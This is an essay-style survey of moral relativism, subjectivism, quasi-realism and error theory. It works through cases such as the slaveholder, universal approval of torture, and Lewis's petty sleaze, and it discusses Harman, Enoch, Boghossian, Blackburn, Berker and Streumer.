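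In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes asking students in class whether it would be wrong for invulnerable Martians to harm us. The Martians do not care about human beings and have "no reason whatsoever" to refrain from harming them. Some students say it would not be wrong. Others say it would, but withdraw the answer when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third group insists that he must have meant no *selfish* reason, because they can't see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman offers these exchanges as a test of who is intuitively a relativist. The exchanges can't establish whether relativism is true, since the third group denies that there could be Martians like the ones he describes.

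Relativism also allows for moral truth without moral facts beyond human practices. Harman compares wrongness to motion. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the platform and at rest relative to the carriage, and there is no further question of whether the passenger is *really* moving. Similarly, an act can be wrong relative to one set of moral demands and not relative to another. If people used to assume that wrongness was absolute, they can drop the assumption and keep the word, as physicists kept "simultaneous" after Einstein, though nihilists would rather drop the word too. On Harman's view, moral facts concern the demands people accept and the reasons they have, so nobody needs to ask where else such facts might be or how we could detect them.

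### A slaveholder, his neighbours and us

If wrongness is relative to standards, whose standards count when one person judges another? For example, a slaveholder might live in a society whose standards permit slavery. His neighbours say he does nothing wrong, but we say he does.

Suppose also that he and his neighbours know all the relevant facts, which is a generous assumption. Wong quotes an 1859 speech in which a proslavery lawyer claimed that Nature had denied Black people the intellect to govern and the will to work. If someone approves of slavery only because he believes such falsehoods, the demand not to enslave people applies to him even on Harman's view.

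An agent relativist judges the slaveholder by working through these steps:

- The act belongs to the slaveholder, so his society's standards count.
- Those standards permit slavery.
- So his act is permissible, and anyone who calls it wrong is mistaken, including us.

An appraiser relativist starts from the person who is speaking:

- When the neighbours speak, their standards count. These permit slavery, so "he does nothing wrong" is true when they say it.
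- When we speak, our standards count. These forbid slavery, so "he does wrong" is true when we say it.

| | Neighbours: "He does nothing wrong" | We: "He does wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent relativism | True | False |
| Appraiser relativism | True | True |
| Objectivism, as most objectivists apply it | False | True |

An appraiser relativist can say that the neighbours speak truly without agreeing with them. As Harman points out, if Jack says "I am sick" and is right, it doesn't follow that Harman is sick. The neighbours' words are true because they fit the neighbours' standards, and we can accept this while condemning both the standards and the slaveholder.

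"Standards" might mean an individual's or a society's. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, defines both forms of relativism by culture: an agent relativist applies the norms of the agent's culture, and an appraiser relativist applies those of the speaker's. (Tilley rejects both forms and takes their names from the philosopher David Lyons.) But a person can belong to several cultures. Kagan asks in *Relativism* which code binds an American Hindu who belongs to the Mob. It is also unclear whether our slaveholder, if he travels to a country that forbids slavery, is bound by his own society's code or by that country's. More seriously, the enslaved people lived in the same society, and the claim that the society's standards permitted slavery leaves out theirs.

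Kagan also finds agent relativism odd because moral codes rarely apply only to the societies that hold them. The slaveholders' code would permit slavery for everyone, not just for people like them, while ours forbids anyone to own slaves. The agent relativist has to conclude that both societies are mistaken about outsiders.

### The racist, the reformer and the duty to tolerate

Textbook objections to relativism often apply only to agent relativism. In *Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible*, Travis Talks complains about a paper by the philosophers Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson. They write that on individual relativism, a racist acts rightly as long as he lives up to his own standards. Critics make the same point about a conscientious Nazi. Agent relativism does imply this, which is a good reason to reject it. On appraiser relativism, the standards are those of the person judging,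 so we are right when we say that the Nazi does wrong, even if he follows his own code faithfully.

Harman can't take this way out. He thinks relativists misuse language when they say what somebody ought to do, unless that person accepts the morality in question, so he combines the two forms of relativism. If a clear-headed Nazi shares none of our standards, Harman cannot say it is wrong of him to kill. Harman can still call the killings terrible and say we ought to prevent them.

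The objection about reformers is harder to escape. Imagine an abolitionist who lives among slaveholders. Under agent relativism, the abolitionist is mistaken by definition, because a slaveholder who conforms to his society's standards does nothing wrong. Appraiser relativists today can say that the abolitionist was right, because their own standards forbid slavery. But if the standards that count are those of the speaker's culture, as in Tilley's definition, then "slavery is wrong" was false when the abolitionist said it.

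A relativist could reply that the society's more fundamental standards already condemned slavery, whatever most people thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the arguments against slavery that Americans made before the Civil War. This reply may well work for that society, but it fails for one whose most fundamental standards also approve of slavery. The relativist could instead let each speaker's own standards count. But then the abolitionist and the slaveholder both speak truly, and morality loses the shared authority that draws many people to relativism about societies.

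People also object that relativists have to tolerate everything. This objection has some force against agent relativism, since it is hard to justify stopping a man who is doing nothing wrong. Even so, stopping him would be *our* act, and our standards might well require it. The objection has no force against appraiser relativism. Travis Talks imagines an attacker with a flamethrower who sincerely believes he has a moral duty to burn Talks alive. A relativist in this position may believe that the attacker is acting wrongly, and may fight back.

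### Opponents who both speak truly

Appraiser relativism has problems too. It implies that the slaveholder's neighbours say something true when they say he does nothing wrong, and that a committed Nazi would too if he called the Holocaust good. Travis Talks replies that this sounds worse than it is, because on subjectivism the Nazi's statement means only that he approves of the Holocaust, which nobody denies. That is fair, but the view is still hard to accept, because most of us thought the Nazi was saying something false about the Holocaust, and subjectivism implies that he was saying something true about himself.

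Some relativists can avoid this result. *Beyond minimalism* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of relativist. The first kind thinks that a moral sentence expresses different claims in different contexts. The second thinks that it expresses one claim, whose truth varies with the person assessing it. On the second view, we can call the neighbours' claim false because we are the ones assessing it, and they can call ours false for the same reason.

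A second problem is that a group may be unable to make mistakes about its basic standards. Its members can misjudge what those standards imply, but if moral truth is relative to the standards themselves, the standards can't be mistaken. In the universal-approval case, people who approve of the torture as a matter of basic principle would then be right to call it permissible, and any of them who had doubts could settle the question by surveying the others. Relativists could count only standards that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. But this raises the question, posed in the encyclopedia entry, of why only members of that society should be consulted, rather than all reasonable and well-informed people.

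The remaining objection, which also underlies Enoch's abortion example, is that two people have little to argue about if what they say is true in both cases. Someone in Australia who says "it's raining here" does not contradict someone in Boston who says "it's not raining here". If the neighbours are talking about their standards and we are talking about ours, we don't seem to contradict each other either. Harman partly accepts this. He thinks that relativists who argue about whether something is wrong presuppose that they share a morality. If they find out they don't, in his view, they should stop phrasing their claims that way.

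The philosopher Charles Stevenson suggested a better reply, that people can disagree in attitude without disagreeing in belief. If one friend says "Let's get a coffee" and another says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, though neither has said anything true or false. We want slavery abolished and the slaveholder wants it to continue, so we are in conflict even if both sides describe their own standards correctly.

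Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested whether people think of moral disagreement in this way. Their participants read about Dylan, who stabs a random passer-by to try out an expensive new knife. Jim says that Dylan's act was morally wrong, and Sam says that it wasn't. Some participants read that Sam came from Jim's own culture, others that he belonged to a tribe in the Amazon, and others that he was an extraterrestrial. Each participant then rated one statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In the first experiment, with 248 people, the statement was either that at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect, or that it was appropriate for Jim to reject Sam's claim by saying "No". In the second, with 521 people, it was either the same statement about incorrectness or that Jim and Sam disagree.

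| Who Sam is | One must be incorrect (first experiment) | "No" is appropriate | One must be incorrect (second experiment) | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Jim's culture | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| From an Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An extraterrestrial | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

As Sam became more alien, people grew less sure that somebody had to be mistaken, but they still thought that he and Jim disagreed. The gap between ratings on the two questions was statistically significant only for the extraterrestrial in the first experiment, but in all three cases in the second. A third experiment, with 299 people, compared the stabbing with an extraterrestrial's claim that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter. For the Napoleon claim, people mostly thought both that Jim could say "No" (5.6) and that someone had to be incorrect (5.2). For the stabbing, the ratings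 were 5.1 and 3.7.

These results weaken the argument that people who disagree must be making incompatible claims, but they do less to support relativism. An average of 3.8 or 4.2 is close to the middle of the scale, so participants were undecided about the extraterrestrial, not convinced that both speakers could be right. When Sam came from Jim's own culture, participants tended to think that at least one of them was mistaken, and most people we argue with come from our own culture. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the experiments don't show how many people would say both that Jim and Sam disagree and that neither has to be incorrect. Khoo and Knobe present their results as evidence about moral language, and say that the argument doesn't depend on whether the participants' answers are true.

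### Why we don't toss a coin about slavery

Enoch argues that it would be a mistake to handle moral disagreement as we handle other clashes of attitude, though this may be what we should do if moral disagreement is itself a clash of attitudes. In Björnsson and Francén Olinder's account, his argument begins with two people who have decided to spend the evening together. One wants to play tennis and the other to see a film. Neither should insist, and they ought to toss a coin or take turns. Enoch calls this principle Impartiality.

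In Enoch's next case, two people are planning an experiment on animals. One method would make the animals suffer seriously, and the other would avoid this but cost slightly more. The first person wants to avoid the suffering because it is bad, and the second thinks that animal suffering doesn't matter morally. A coin toss seems wrong, and the first person may stand firm. Likewise, if two people are defusing a bomb and one knows that they must cut the red wire, that person should not compromise with the other, who wants to cut the blue. Enoch concludes that moral conflicts are not conflicts of mere preference. If they were, we would be obliged to compromise with the slaveholder.

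This argument directly refutes only the view that *Robust realism* (2026), a teaching handout, calls "Caricaturized Subjectivism", on which moral judgements report preferences like a preference for tennis. Enoch concedes that nobody holds this view, so he has to argue that more sophisticated views face the same problem. He also concedes that Impartiality has exceptions. If one friend hates tennis and the other only slightly prefers it, a coin toss may not be fair. A subjectivist could argue that moral conflicts are among the exceptions.

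Björnsson and Francén Olinder think that relativists can explain the difference between the two kinds of conflict. To judge an act right, they suggest, is to judge that it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. Someone who insists on tennis treats a preference as more important just because it is their own. But someone who has reached a moral judgement has already weighed the preferences involved, so giving way would mean acting on what they regard as the wrong weighting. A relativist might say that speakers making moral judgements invoke their own basic standards for living and working together. We should expect such standards to favour compromise about how to spend an evening, but we should not expect people to treat the standards themselves as one more preference to balance, because they use them to decide how to balance preferences.

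This answers the argument as Enoch states it, but it does not reproduce everything in the bomb case. The person who wants to cut the red wire may insist because the other person is wrong about the wire. A relativist has to say that the person who doesn't care about animals is wrong by the relativist's own standards, and that person can likewise say that the relativist is wrong by theirs.

### Boghossian's dilemma

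Paul Boghossian, a philosopher who defends objective moral truth, argues that relativism is not a stable position. In a talk available from PBS Wisconsin, he accepts the comparison with motion and asks what serves as the frame of reference in morality. He finds two candidates, the circumstances of an act and the moral code of a person or community.

Objectivists accept that right and wrong depend on circumstances. Whether you ought to stop for a stranded motorist may depend on how cold it is and whether anyone else will come, but the norm "if the circumstances are like this, you ought to stop" applies to everyone. The norm that visitors ought to adopt local table manners also applies to everyone. Boghossian points out that no such norm requires visitors to join in if the local custom is to abuse children for fun.

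Boghossian thinks that morality disappears if right and wrong are relative to moral codes. He considers the statements that educating girls is right according to his code and that it is wrong according to the Taliban's. Everybody can accept both, and he objects to the Taliban's code because he accepts the statement about it. Such statements describe what various codes allow, not what anyone should do. Boghossian therefore thinks that someone who replaces moral claims with them has unknowingly become a nihilist.

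Harman answers the first half of the dilemma. He considers the objection that if different demands apply to different people, some more basic demand must explain why, such as a demand that everyone live by the principles they accept. He replies that a demand applies only to some people because only they can rationally accept it. He holds that the only demand on everybody is to be rational, and that this is not a moral demand. He thus keeps a non-relative norm and remains a relativist about morality. Boghossian himself thinks that nobody can avoid norms of rationality, since anyone who argues against them is telling us what it is rational to believe. But a relativist who accepts such norms can no longer reject objective moral facts merely because norms that bind everyone seem mysterious, and has to argue instead from disagreement and from the link between obligation and motives.

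The reply to the second half is that people use moral codes as well as describe them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, when members of a group tell each other that something is "morally right for us", they are saying what they may do. Similarly, "We drive on the left here" describes English custom, but it also tells a visitor which side to drive on. Harman builds this guidance into relativism by counting something as a person's moral framework only if that person has strong reasons to follow its demands.

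This seems enough to distinguish relativism from nihilism among people who share standards. It helps much less with the slaveholder. If he accepts nothing that counts against slavery, telling him it is wrong by our standards gives him no reason to free anyone. We would have to bargain with him or force him, which Boghossian thinks are the only means a nihilist has left.

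## Whether a view based on attitudes can also call the act wrong

We can condemn the slaveholder by our own standards even if he doesn't share them, and we can presumably do the same to people in a thought experiment. A relativist who judges imagined people by our standards will agree with Enoch that sex discrimination would have been wrong even if everyone had favoured it. Enoch's counterfactual test would then fail to distinguish that relativist from an objectivist.

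### One imagined world and four accounts of wrongness

In the actual world we disapprove of torturing infants for fun, but in W, the world of the universal-approval case, everyone approves of it, including the same people who disapprove of it here. Suppose someone in W tortures an infant. Four accounts of what a speaker in our world means by calling this wrong lead to different verdicts.

| What "the torture is wrong" amounts to | Verdict on the torture in W |
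|---|---|
| The torturer's society disapproves of it | Not wrong |
| I disapprove of it, going by my attitudes in W | Not wrong |
| It offends the attitudes I actually have | Wrong |
| Expressivism: I am expressing my disapproval of it | Wrong |

The torturer's society approves of the act, so it is not wrong on the account in the top row. The speaker also approves in W, so the account in the second row gives the same answer. But the speaker actually disapproves of what the torturer in W does, and the account in the third row judges the act by that attitude, so on that account it is wrong. Expressivists reach the same verdict without saying that wrongness consists in anybody's attitudes. Someone who is appalled when thinking about the torture in W will express that disapproval by calling it wrong.

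Only two of the four accounts therefore give the unwelcome answer, and people who say "yes, still wrong" have not shown that they are objectivists. Travis Talks discusses this case in a defence of subjectivism and complains that realists treat that "yes" as an admission of realism. Talks thinks the question is ambiguous, because it could be asking for our moral opinion of the torture in W or asking whether the proposition "torturing babies for fun is wrong" would be true in W. Talks answers yes to the first question and no to the second. If the proposition just means that Talks disapproves of the torture, it is false in a world where Talks doesn't disapprove of it.

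Talks compares the moral opinion to looking at a friend's baby photograph and saying "you were so cute back then". The two friends met as adults, so the speaker had no view about the baby at the time. The remark applies a present taste to a past scene, which is not odd.

The comparison works for the opinion, but it is hard to keep the two questions apart. If grass would still be green in W, then the proposition that grass is green would be true in W. Talks has to say that the torture would be wrong in W even though the proposition that it is wrong would be false there, which is strange. Elsewhere in the same passage, Talks says that the *actual* Talks's negative evaluation applies to all possible worlds. This suggests a better position, on which "wrong" is about actual attitudes and the proposition is true in W.

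### Rigidified attitudes

An account of this kind is rigidified, meaning that it ties wrongness to the attitudes we actually have, even when we are talking about situations in which we would have different ones. We do something similar in ordinary speech. When a father says that his daughter could have been taller than she is, he is comparing her height in an imagined situation with her actual height.

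To state the difference exactly, let D(w) be the set of acts we disapprove of in world w, and let @ be the actual world.

- Without rigidifying, an act in world w is wrong if and only if it belongs to D(w).
- With rigidifying, an act in world w is wrong if and only if it belongs to D(@).

Torturing infants for fun belongs to D(@), the set of acts disapproved of in the actual world, but not to D(W), the set disapproved of in W. On the rigidified account, D(@) determines what is wrong in every world, so the torture is wrong in all of them, including W.

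But "actual" works like "here". When people in W speak of the attitudes they actually have, they mean the ones they have in W. If they use "wrong" by the same rule as we do, it applies to the acts in D(W), and they can truly say that torturing infants is not wrong.

| Who is speaking, and about which torture | "I disapprove of it" | "It offends the attitudes I actually have" |
|---|---|---|
| We, about torture in our world | Wrong | Wrong |
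| We, about torture in W | Not wrong | Wrong |
| People in W, about torture in W | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| People in W, about torture in our world | Wrong | Not wrong |

Without rigidifying, the verdict depends on which world the torture happens in, and both groups of speakers agree about each case. Rigidifying makes the verdict depend on who is speaking instead. The relativist then gets the right answer about W, but people in W get the opposite answer by the same method and are just as correct.

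### Lewis and petty sleaze

David Lewis found this difficulty in his own theory. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), first read to the Aristotelian Society in 1989, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* explains that, for Lewis, valuing a thing means desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking. Pigden also repeats a story that Lewis opened the talk by joking, "I am the person Moore warned you against." G. E. Moore had argued in 1903 that "good" can't mean "what we desire to desire", because we can sensibly wonder whether what we desire to desire is good.

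Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", as Nolan (2021) notes in *What Would Lewis Do?*. The ideal conditions are one of the additions, and they matter for W. Perhaps people there approve of the torture only because they have never properly imagined what it is like for the infant. If imagining it would turn them against the torture, then it isn't something they are ideally disposed to value, and the theory does not count it as a value in W. The awkward case is one where approval would survive any amount of imagination. (Lewis's theory is about what is good, and Nolan points out that Lewis did not think the right act is always the one that does most good. A theory of wrongness would need something more, but it would meet the same difficulty.)

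Lewis's example was petty sleaze. Suppose we had been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value it. The plain version of the theory implies that petty sleaze would then have been good, which seems absurd. The rigidified version avoids this result because it defines good by our actual dispositions, which are against petty sleaze.

Lewis thought that rigidifying makes the worry harder to express but doesn't get rid of it. We might have been disposed to value petty sleaze and still have used the word "value" as we do now, to pick out whatever we are actually disposed to value. In one good sense we would have meant the same by the word, and we would have spoken truly if we had said that petty sleaze was a value.

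In an old riddle, a horse would still have four legs if we called a tail a leg, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. People who used "leg" in the new way could truly say "a horse has five legs", but they would mean something else by it, so they wouldn't be disagreeing with us. Lewis's point stops a relativist from treating "torture is fine", as people say it in W, in the same way. People in W still follow our rule for using "wrong", and it leads them to approve of torture.

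Lewis admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. He took the discomfort as a sign that we expect values to be fixed in a way that our dispositions are not. He did not believe that anything could meet this expectation along with our others, such as that recognising a value tends to move us. Strictly speaking, then, nothing deserves the name "value", and Mackie's error theory is right. But the things we are ideally disposed to value deserve the name imperfectly, which may be good enough if we speak loosely. Lewis preferred to say, much as Harman does about wrongness, that value has turned out to be a bit different from what some people supposed.

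Some philosophers think the fit is worse than Lewis allowed. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir 2020) quotes his claim that when we investigate values, we ignore the possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value. His theory explains this by holding that "no such possibility exists". Svavarsdóttir doubts that we do ignore it, since someone can care a great deal about keeping the house spotless and still doubt that spotlessness has great value. Lewis also asked critics to describe in detail a case where a specific thing is a value but we aren't disposed to value it, or the reverse, and said he had no idea how to fill in the details. Svavarsdóttir thinks they can be filled in, and suggests theological ones. She concludes that the theory fails as an analysis of our ordinary concept, but leaves open whether it could work as a reform of that concept.

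That is close to where Lewis ended up. But it creates a problem for the relativist, because someone who recommends a reform admits that people now mean something else by "value", and it was their present meaning that made petty sleaze and the torture in W seem so clearly bad.

### Blackburn's four steps

Expressivists have no definition to rigidify. Simon Blackburn, the founder of quasi-realism, thinks they can simply deny that wrongness depends on our attitudes, and mean it. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, divides Blackburn's treatment into four steps. Applied to torture, they go like this:

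1. Blackburn takes "torture is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean the same as "if we did not disapprove of torture, it would not be wrong".
2. He uses his expressivist account of conditionals to explain what state of mind someone expresses by asserting this.
3. He uses his account of negation to explain what state of mind someone expresses by denying it.
4. He argues that both the assertion and the denial are moral claims. The assertion is repugnant and the denial is admirable, so he makes the denial.

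Roughly, Blackburn dislikes people who stop objecting to torture in an imagined world as soon as they learn that everyone there approves. He expresses this dislike by saying "It would be wrong even if we approved", which is a moral claim, just as "don't trust a doctor who takes bribes from drug companies" is. Berker quotes him as insisting, "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing".

If it is a moral claim that some things would have been wrong whatever people believed, how can people with opposite moral views agree on it? Blackburn answers in *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*, a reply to a paper by Street. He describes soft-hearted Ben, who thinks that kicking dogs would have been wrong even if we had thought it right, and flinty Ann, who thinks it would have been fine even if we had thought it wrong. Each imagines feeling differently about dogs but still judges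 by the feelings they actually have. They both accept the claim, but they have different things in mind. Similarly, two people can agree that John said something true at breakfast while thinking of different remarks.

Critics reply that Blackburn has answered a moral question when they were asking a theoretical one. They accept that he condemns the torture in W, but want to know whether, on his view, the wrongness of torture consists in anything apart from the attitudes of people who condemn it. According to Berker, critics have focused almost entirely on the fourth step. Their standard objection is that "wrong because we disapprove" has an external, metaethical reading as well as a moral one, and that a quasi-realist has to accept it on the external reading.

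Blackburn answers that nobody can stand outside all values to ask the external question. Street had argued that evolution shaped our moral attitudes, and that if moral truth is independent of them, we have no reason to think evolution pushed us towards it. Blackburn replies that we can only judge evolution's effect on our attitudes by using values we hold, such as preferring happiness to misery or admiring sympathy, and that by those values it has done rather well in places. Street accepts a similar procedure for perception. To explain why evolution made us good at detecting medium-sized objects, she cites a log she tripped over the day before, and so relies on perception while explaining why it is reliable. Blackburn thinks that anyone who demands more in ethics is asking for what the global sceptic asks for about perception. He adds that he meant to earn the right only to what is worth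 keeping in everyday thought, not to everything an extreme realist might say.

He also uses the argument against Street. She allows that people can correct some of their values in light of their other values, so she too must accept that an act might have been wrong even though her group thought otherwise. Any problem this raises for his view is also a problem for hers.

A more direct reply seems better. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, reports a comparison by the philosopher Mark Schroeder. For an expressivist, "lying is wrong" is related to disapproval of lying in the same way that "grass is green" is related to the belief that grass is green. My belief explains why I say that grass is green, but it does not make the grass green. Similarly, my disapproval can explain why I call the torture wrong without making it wrong. Unlike a subjectivist, an expressivist does not think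 that the sentence is *about* the disapproval.

This disposes of the charge that expressivism is just subjectivism in disguise, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. We can explain what it is for grass to be green in terms of pigments and light, without mentioning anyone's beliefs. If we ask a quasi-realist what it is for the torture to be wrong, they cite the infant's agony, as an objectivist would. But if we then ask what calling the agony a reason against the act adds to calling it agony, the quasi-realist talks about our attitudes and the objectivist doesn't. This difference remains even if nobody can express it by giving a different verdict on W.

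### What "because" means

Berker thinks the critics have attacked the wrong step. He objects to the first, where Blackburn treats a claim about what makes torture wrong as a claim about what would be true if we felt differently.

The "because" in "torture is wrong because we disapprove of it" expresses grounding, a non-causal kind of explanation. Berker's examples include "Xanthippe is a widow because Socrates died". Her being a widow consists partly in his death, rather than being an effect of it. By contrast, a conditional such as "if Socrates had not died, Xanthippe would not be a widow" means only that his death and her widowhood go together across imagined situations.

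To show that these come apart, Berker adapts an example from Michael DePaul. Suppose that a simple utilitarianism is correct, so that we must always do whatever produces most happiness, and suppose that some act A does this. Consider four claims:

| Claim | True or false? |
|---|---|
| If A did not maximise happiness, it would not be required | True |
| If A were not required, it would not maximise happiness | True |
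| A is required because it maximises happiness | True |
| A maximises happiness because it is required | False |

The "because" holds in only one direction, although the conditionals hold in both. If "p because q" just meant "if not q, then not p", the claim in the bottom row would be true, since the conditional in the second row is true. A reader can see this without believing utilitarianism, by understanding what utilitarians mean. They are clearly not saying that being obligatory makes an act pleasant.

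Blackburn might make a weaker claim, that "torture is wrong because we disapprove" *implies* the conditional. Since he rejects the conditional, he could still reject the "because". Berker has three objections. First, Blackburn set out to explain what talk of dependence means, and the weaker claim would not explain it. Second, without such an explanation, it is unclear why he should believe in the implication. Third, the implication seems to fail where one thing has two grounds, each of which would have been enough.

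A moral theory of this kind is easy to invent. Suppose that causing agony for fun is enough to make an act wrong, and that everyone's disapproval is also enough. Torturing infants has both features in the actual world, or near enough, and only the first in W, so it would still be wrong in W. Yet on this theory our disapproval is one of the things that make it wrong in the actual world.

The first premise of the objectivist's short argument was that if the wrongness of the torture depended on whether people approve, universal approval would make the torture permissible. The two-grounds theory and the rigidified theory are both counterexamples. On the rigidified theory, wrongness is *entirely* a matter of attitudes, yet the torture is still wrong in W. Agreeing that the torture is wrong in W therefore doesn't settle what wrongness depends on.

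Objectivists can deal with the two-grounds theory by changing the case to a harmless act that everyone happens to disapprove of, and asking whether disapproval alone makes it wrong. This won't work against the rigidified theory, because it judges every imagined world by our actual attitudes. Against that theory they need a version of the question Socrates put to Euthyphro, which is whether an act is wrong because we disapprove of it or we disapprove of it because it is wrong. It seems to most people that the torture is wrong because of what it does to the infant, not because of something about us, and a relativist can't explain this away by pointing out that our attitudes also condemn torture in other worlds.

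### Berker's repair and the other half of Socrates' question

Berker offers quasi-realism a better account of "because". Attitudes can be based on beliefs, as when someone disapproves of kicking dogs on the basis of a belief that it hurts them. Berker proposes that a person who says "kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them" is expressing disapproval based on that belief. In his words, "talk of normative grounding is the expression of attitudinal basing".

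The proposal explains some ordinary facts about "because". Nobody can sincerely say that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them while denying that it hurts them, since the belief that it hurts them is part of what the speaker expresses. The proposal also lets Blackburn keep his fourth step. Saying that torture is wrong because we disapprove of it would express disapproval of torture that rests on a belief about our own disapproval. A quasi-realist can morally criticize someone who says this for basing their disapproval on the wrong feature of torture. This criticism is about the person's current basis for condemning torture, and no longer about what they would think of W.

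Quasi-realists can now answer the first half of Socrates' question by denying that torture is wrong because we disapprove of it. But they have trouble agreeing with objectivists on the second half, that we disapprove of torture because it is wrong. For an expressivist like Blackburn, believing that torture is wrong amounts to disapproving of it. "I disapprove of torture because I believe it is wrong" then becomes "I disapprove of torture because I disapprove of torture", which is not what people mean by the original sentence.

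Allan Gibbard, another leading expressivist, and Gideon Rosen both suggested to Berker that quasi-realists should avoid the sentence and say instead that they disapprove of torture for reasons such as that it hurts or is inhumane, never just because it is wrong. Berker replies that this does not help, because expressivists still have to explain what the sentence would mean if someone said it. He adds that the two explanations do not conflict, since the pain an act causes may lead me to think it wrong, and thinking it wrong may lead me to disapprove of it.

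Quasi-realists can't yet explain why "we disapprove of torture because it is wrong" sounds true and informative. This gap is perhaps smaller than it looks, because most people who are asked why they disapprove of torture describe what happens to the victim, and quasi-realists can say the same things.

### A subjectivist who borrows Blackburn's methods

If expressivists can talk like objectivists, maybe others can too. Streumer tests this with a very unpromising view, plain subjectivism, on which "is wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by whoever uses the phrase. If Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't, this view seems to make both of their judgements about lying true.

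Streumer lists three things we tend to think about morality that a view based on attitudes appears to rule out. He then describes the attitude that a quasi-realist might say each one expresses.

| What we tend to think | The attitude a quasi-realist might find in it |
|---|---|
| We can be mistaken about whether something is wrong | Approval of being willing to revise our disapproval in response to new information |
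| If one person thinks a thing wrong and another thinks it right, at least one is mistaken | Disapproval of people approving and disapproving of one thing in response to the same facts |
| If we had not thought a thing wrong, it would still have been wrong | Disapproval of doing it in circumstances where we do not disapprove of it |

Streumer's subjectivist also uses the right-hand column, but holds that "it would still have been wrong" *reports* that the user has the attitude in the bottom row, whereas a quasi-realist holds that it *expresses* that attitude. We do have this attitude, since we disapprove of torturing infants even where everyone approves of it. So, on the subjectivist's account, it is true that the torture in W would still be wrong.

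The case of Fred and Susan requires one further change. Streumer takes the "user" to be whoever assesses the judgement, not whoever made it. Fred and Susan can then each call the other's judgement false, as we and the slaveholder's neighbours can under the kind of relativism that makes truth depend on the assessor. This improves on rigidifying. As Streumer notes, a rigidified subjectivist must admit that if she had not disapproved of stealing and had said "stealing is not wrong", she would have spoken truly. A subjectivist who makes this change can call that imagined remark false, because she is assessing it and she does disapprove of stealing. If she disapproves of torture, she can likewise call it false when anyone in W says that torture is fine.

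Streumer imagines two communities that are exactly alike except that quasi-realism is true in one and this subjectivism is true in the other. It is hard to see how you could tell which one you lived in, because people in both accept the same moral sentences and argue in the same ways. If you asked them whether lying is wrong because they disapprove of it, people in both would say no and mention something else, such as the damage that lying does to trust. Streumer thinks the subjectivists are entitled to say no, because on their view wrongness is the property of being disapproved of, so being disapproved of can't also be one of the things that make lying wrong.

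The copying works least well for disagreement. Members of a football club may disapprove of their disagreement over the colour of the new shirts, because it delays the order, and yet think that nobody is mistaken. Someone else may be sure that one side is mistaken about abortion and still be glad that people disagree, because they think argument keeps both sides honest. So the attitude in the middle row of the table doesn't match the thought beside it. Streumer could fairly reply that quasi-realists have the same problem, and that subjectivists can borrow a better attitude as soon as someone finds one. He claims only that if the methods work for expressivists, they work for subjectivists.

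The subjectivist's account of fallibility is not much better. Well-informed people in W might be willing to revise their approval of torture in response to new information, even if no information would change their minds. On that account, they could then truly say that they might be mistaken, though nothing they could learn would reveal the mistake to them.

The view handles the counterfactual itself best, but there is a problem. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of by the user", then "if we had not thought it wrong, it would still have been wrong" might mean "if we had not disapproved of it, we would still have disapproved of it", which is false. Streumer avoids this by giving the whole counterfactual phrase its own meaning. He defends this by saying that a phrase need not have the same structure as the property it stands for, which reductive theories already assume about "wrong". That is easier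 to believe of a single word than of a long phrase, because we normally understand a long phrase through its words. A subjectivist could do without the special meaning by holding the assessor's actual attitudes fixed, as rigidified theories do for the speaker's.

Streumer's subjectivists deny that disapproval makes lying wrong, but they accept that being wrong *is* being disapproved of. Cuneo defines stance-independence in terms of what a fact consists in. By that definition, their morality depends on stances as much as any other subjectivist's, though their verdict on W makes this hard to see.

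Streumer thinks that objectivists will find the same thing missing from both of his communities, and he describes it using a distinction from the philosopher John MacFarlane. Suppose that we judge the torture wrong, and that someone in W judges it permissible. Quasi-realists and Streumer's subjectivists can say that if our judgement is accurate as we assess it, the other is inaccurate *as we assess it*. An objectivist adds that the other judgement is inaccurate even as the person in W assesses it. On the views that start from attitudes, each judgement may be accurate as the person who makes it assesses it, although nobody ever occupies a position from which both are accurate.

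Objectivists may instead conclude from Streumer's argument that if these methods can make even plain subjectivism sound like objectivism, something is wrong with the methods, and expressivists should not rely on them either. Streumer accepts that they may react this way. The reaction is reasonable, at least to the claim that quasi-realism captures everything we mean, but it doesn't show which borrowed step is at fault.

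If an objectivist protests that *reality* determines which moral judgements are correct, a quasi-realist can take this to express approval of forming our attitudes in response to facts, and agree with it. The quasi-realist can respond to every further protest in the same way. Streumer argues that quasi-realists who always did this would accept everything that objectivists accept and reject everything that they reject, so they would start out defending a theory based on attitudes and end up believing in objectivism.

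## Nihilism and the claim that the act is not wrong even now

A quasi-realist who comes to accept objectivism still has to show that the moral truths objectivists describe exist. Error theorists agree with objectivists about what such truths would have to be like, but deny that there are any.

### Witches, water and wrongness

*Ethics Without Errors* (Dines 2023) divides Richard Joyce's (2001) general recipe for error theories into two steps. The conceptual step is to find a belief about a subject that people could not give up without changing the subject. The substantive step is to show that nothing in the world fits the belief. One of Joyce's examples is "tapu", a Polynesian word for a kind of uncleanness that resides in objects, passes to people by contact and can be removed by rituals such as washing. Nothing has these features, so nothing is tapu. Similarly, nobody has ever been a witch,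 because a witch has to have magical powers and nobody has ever had them.

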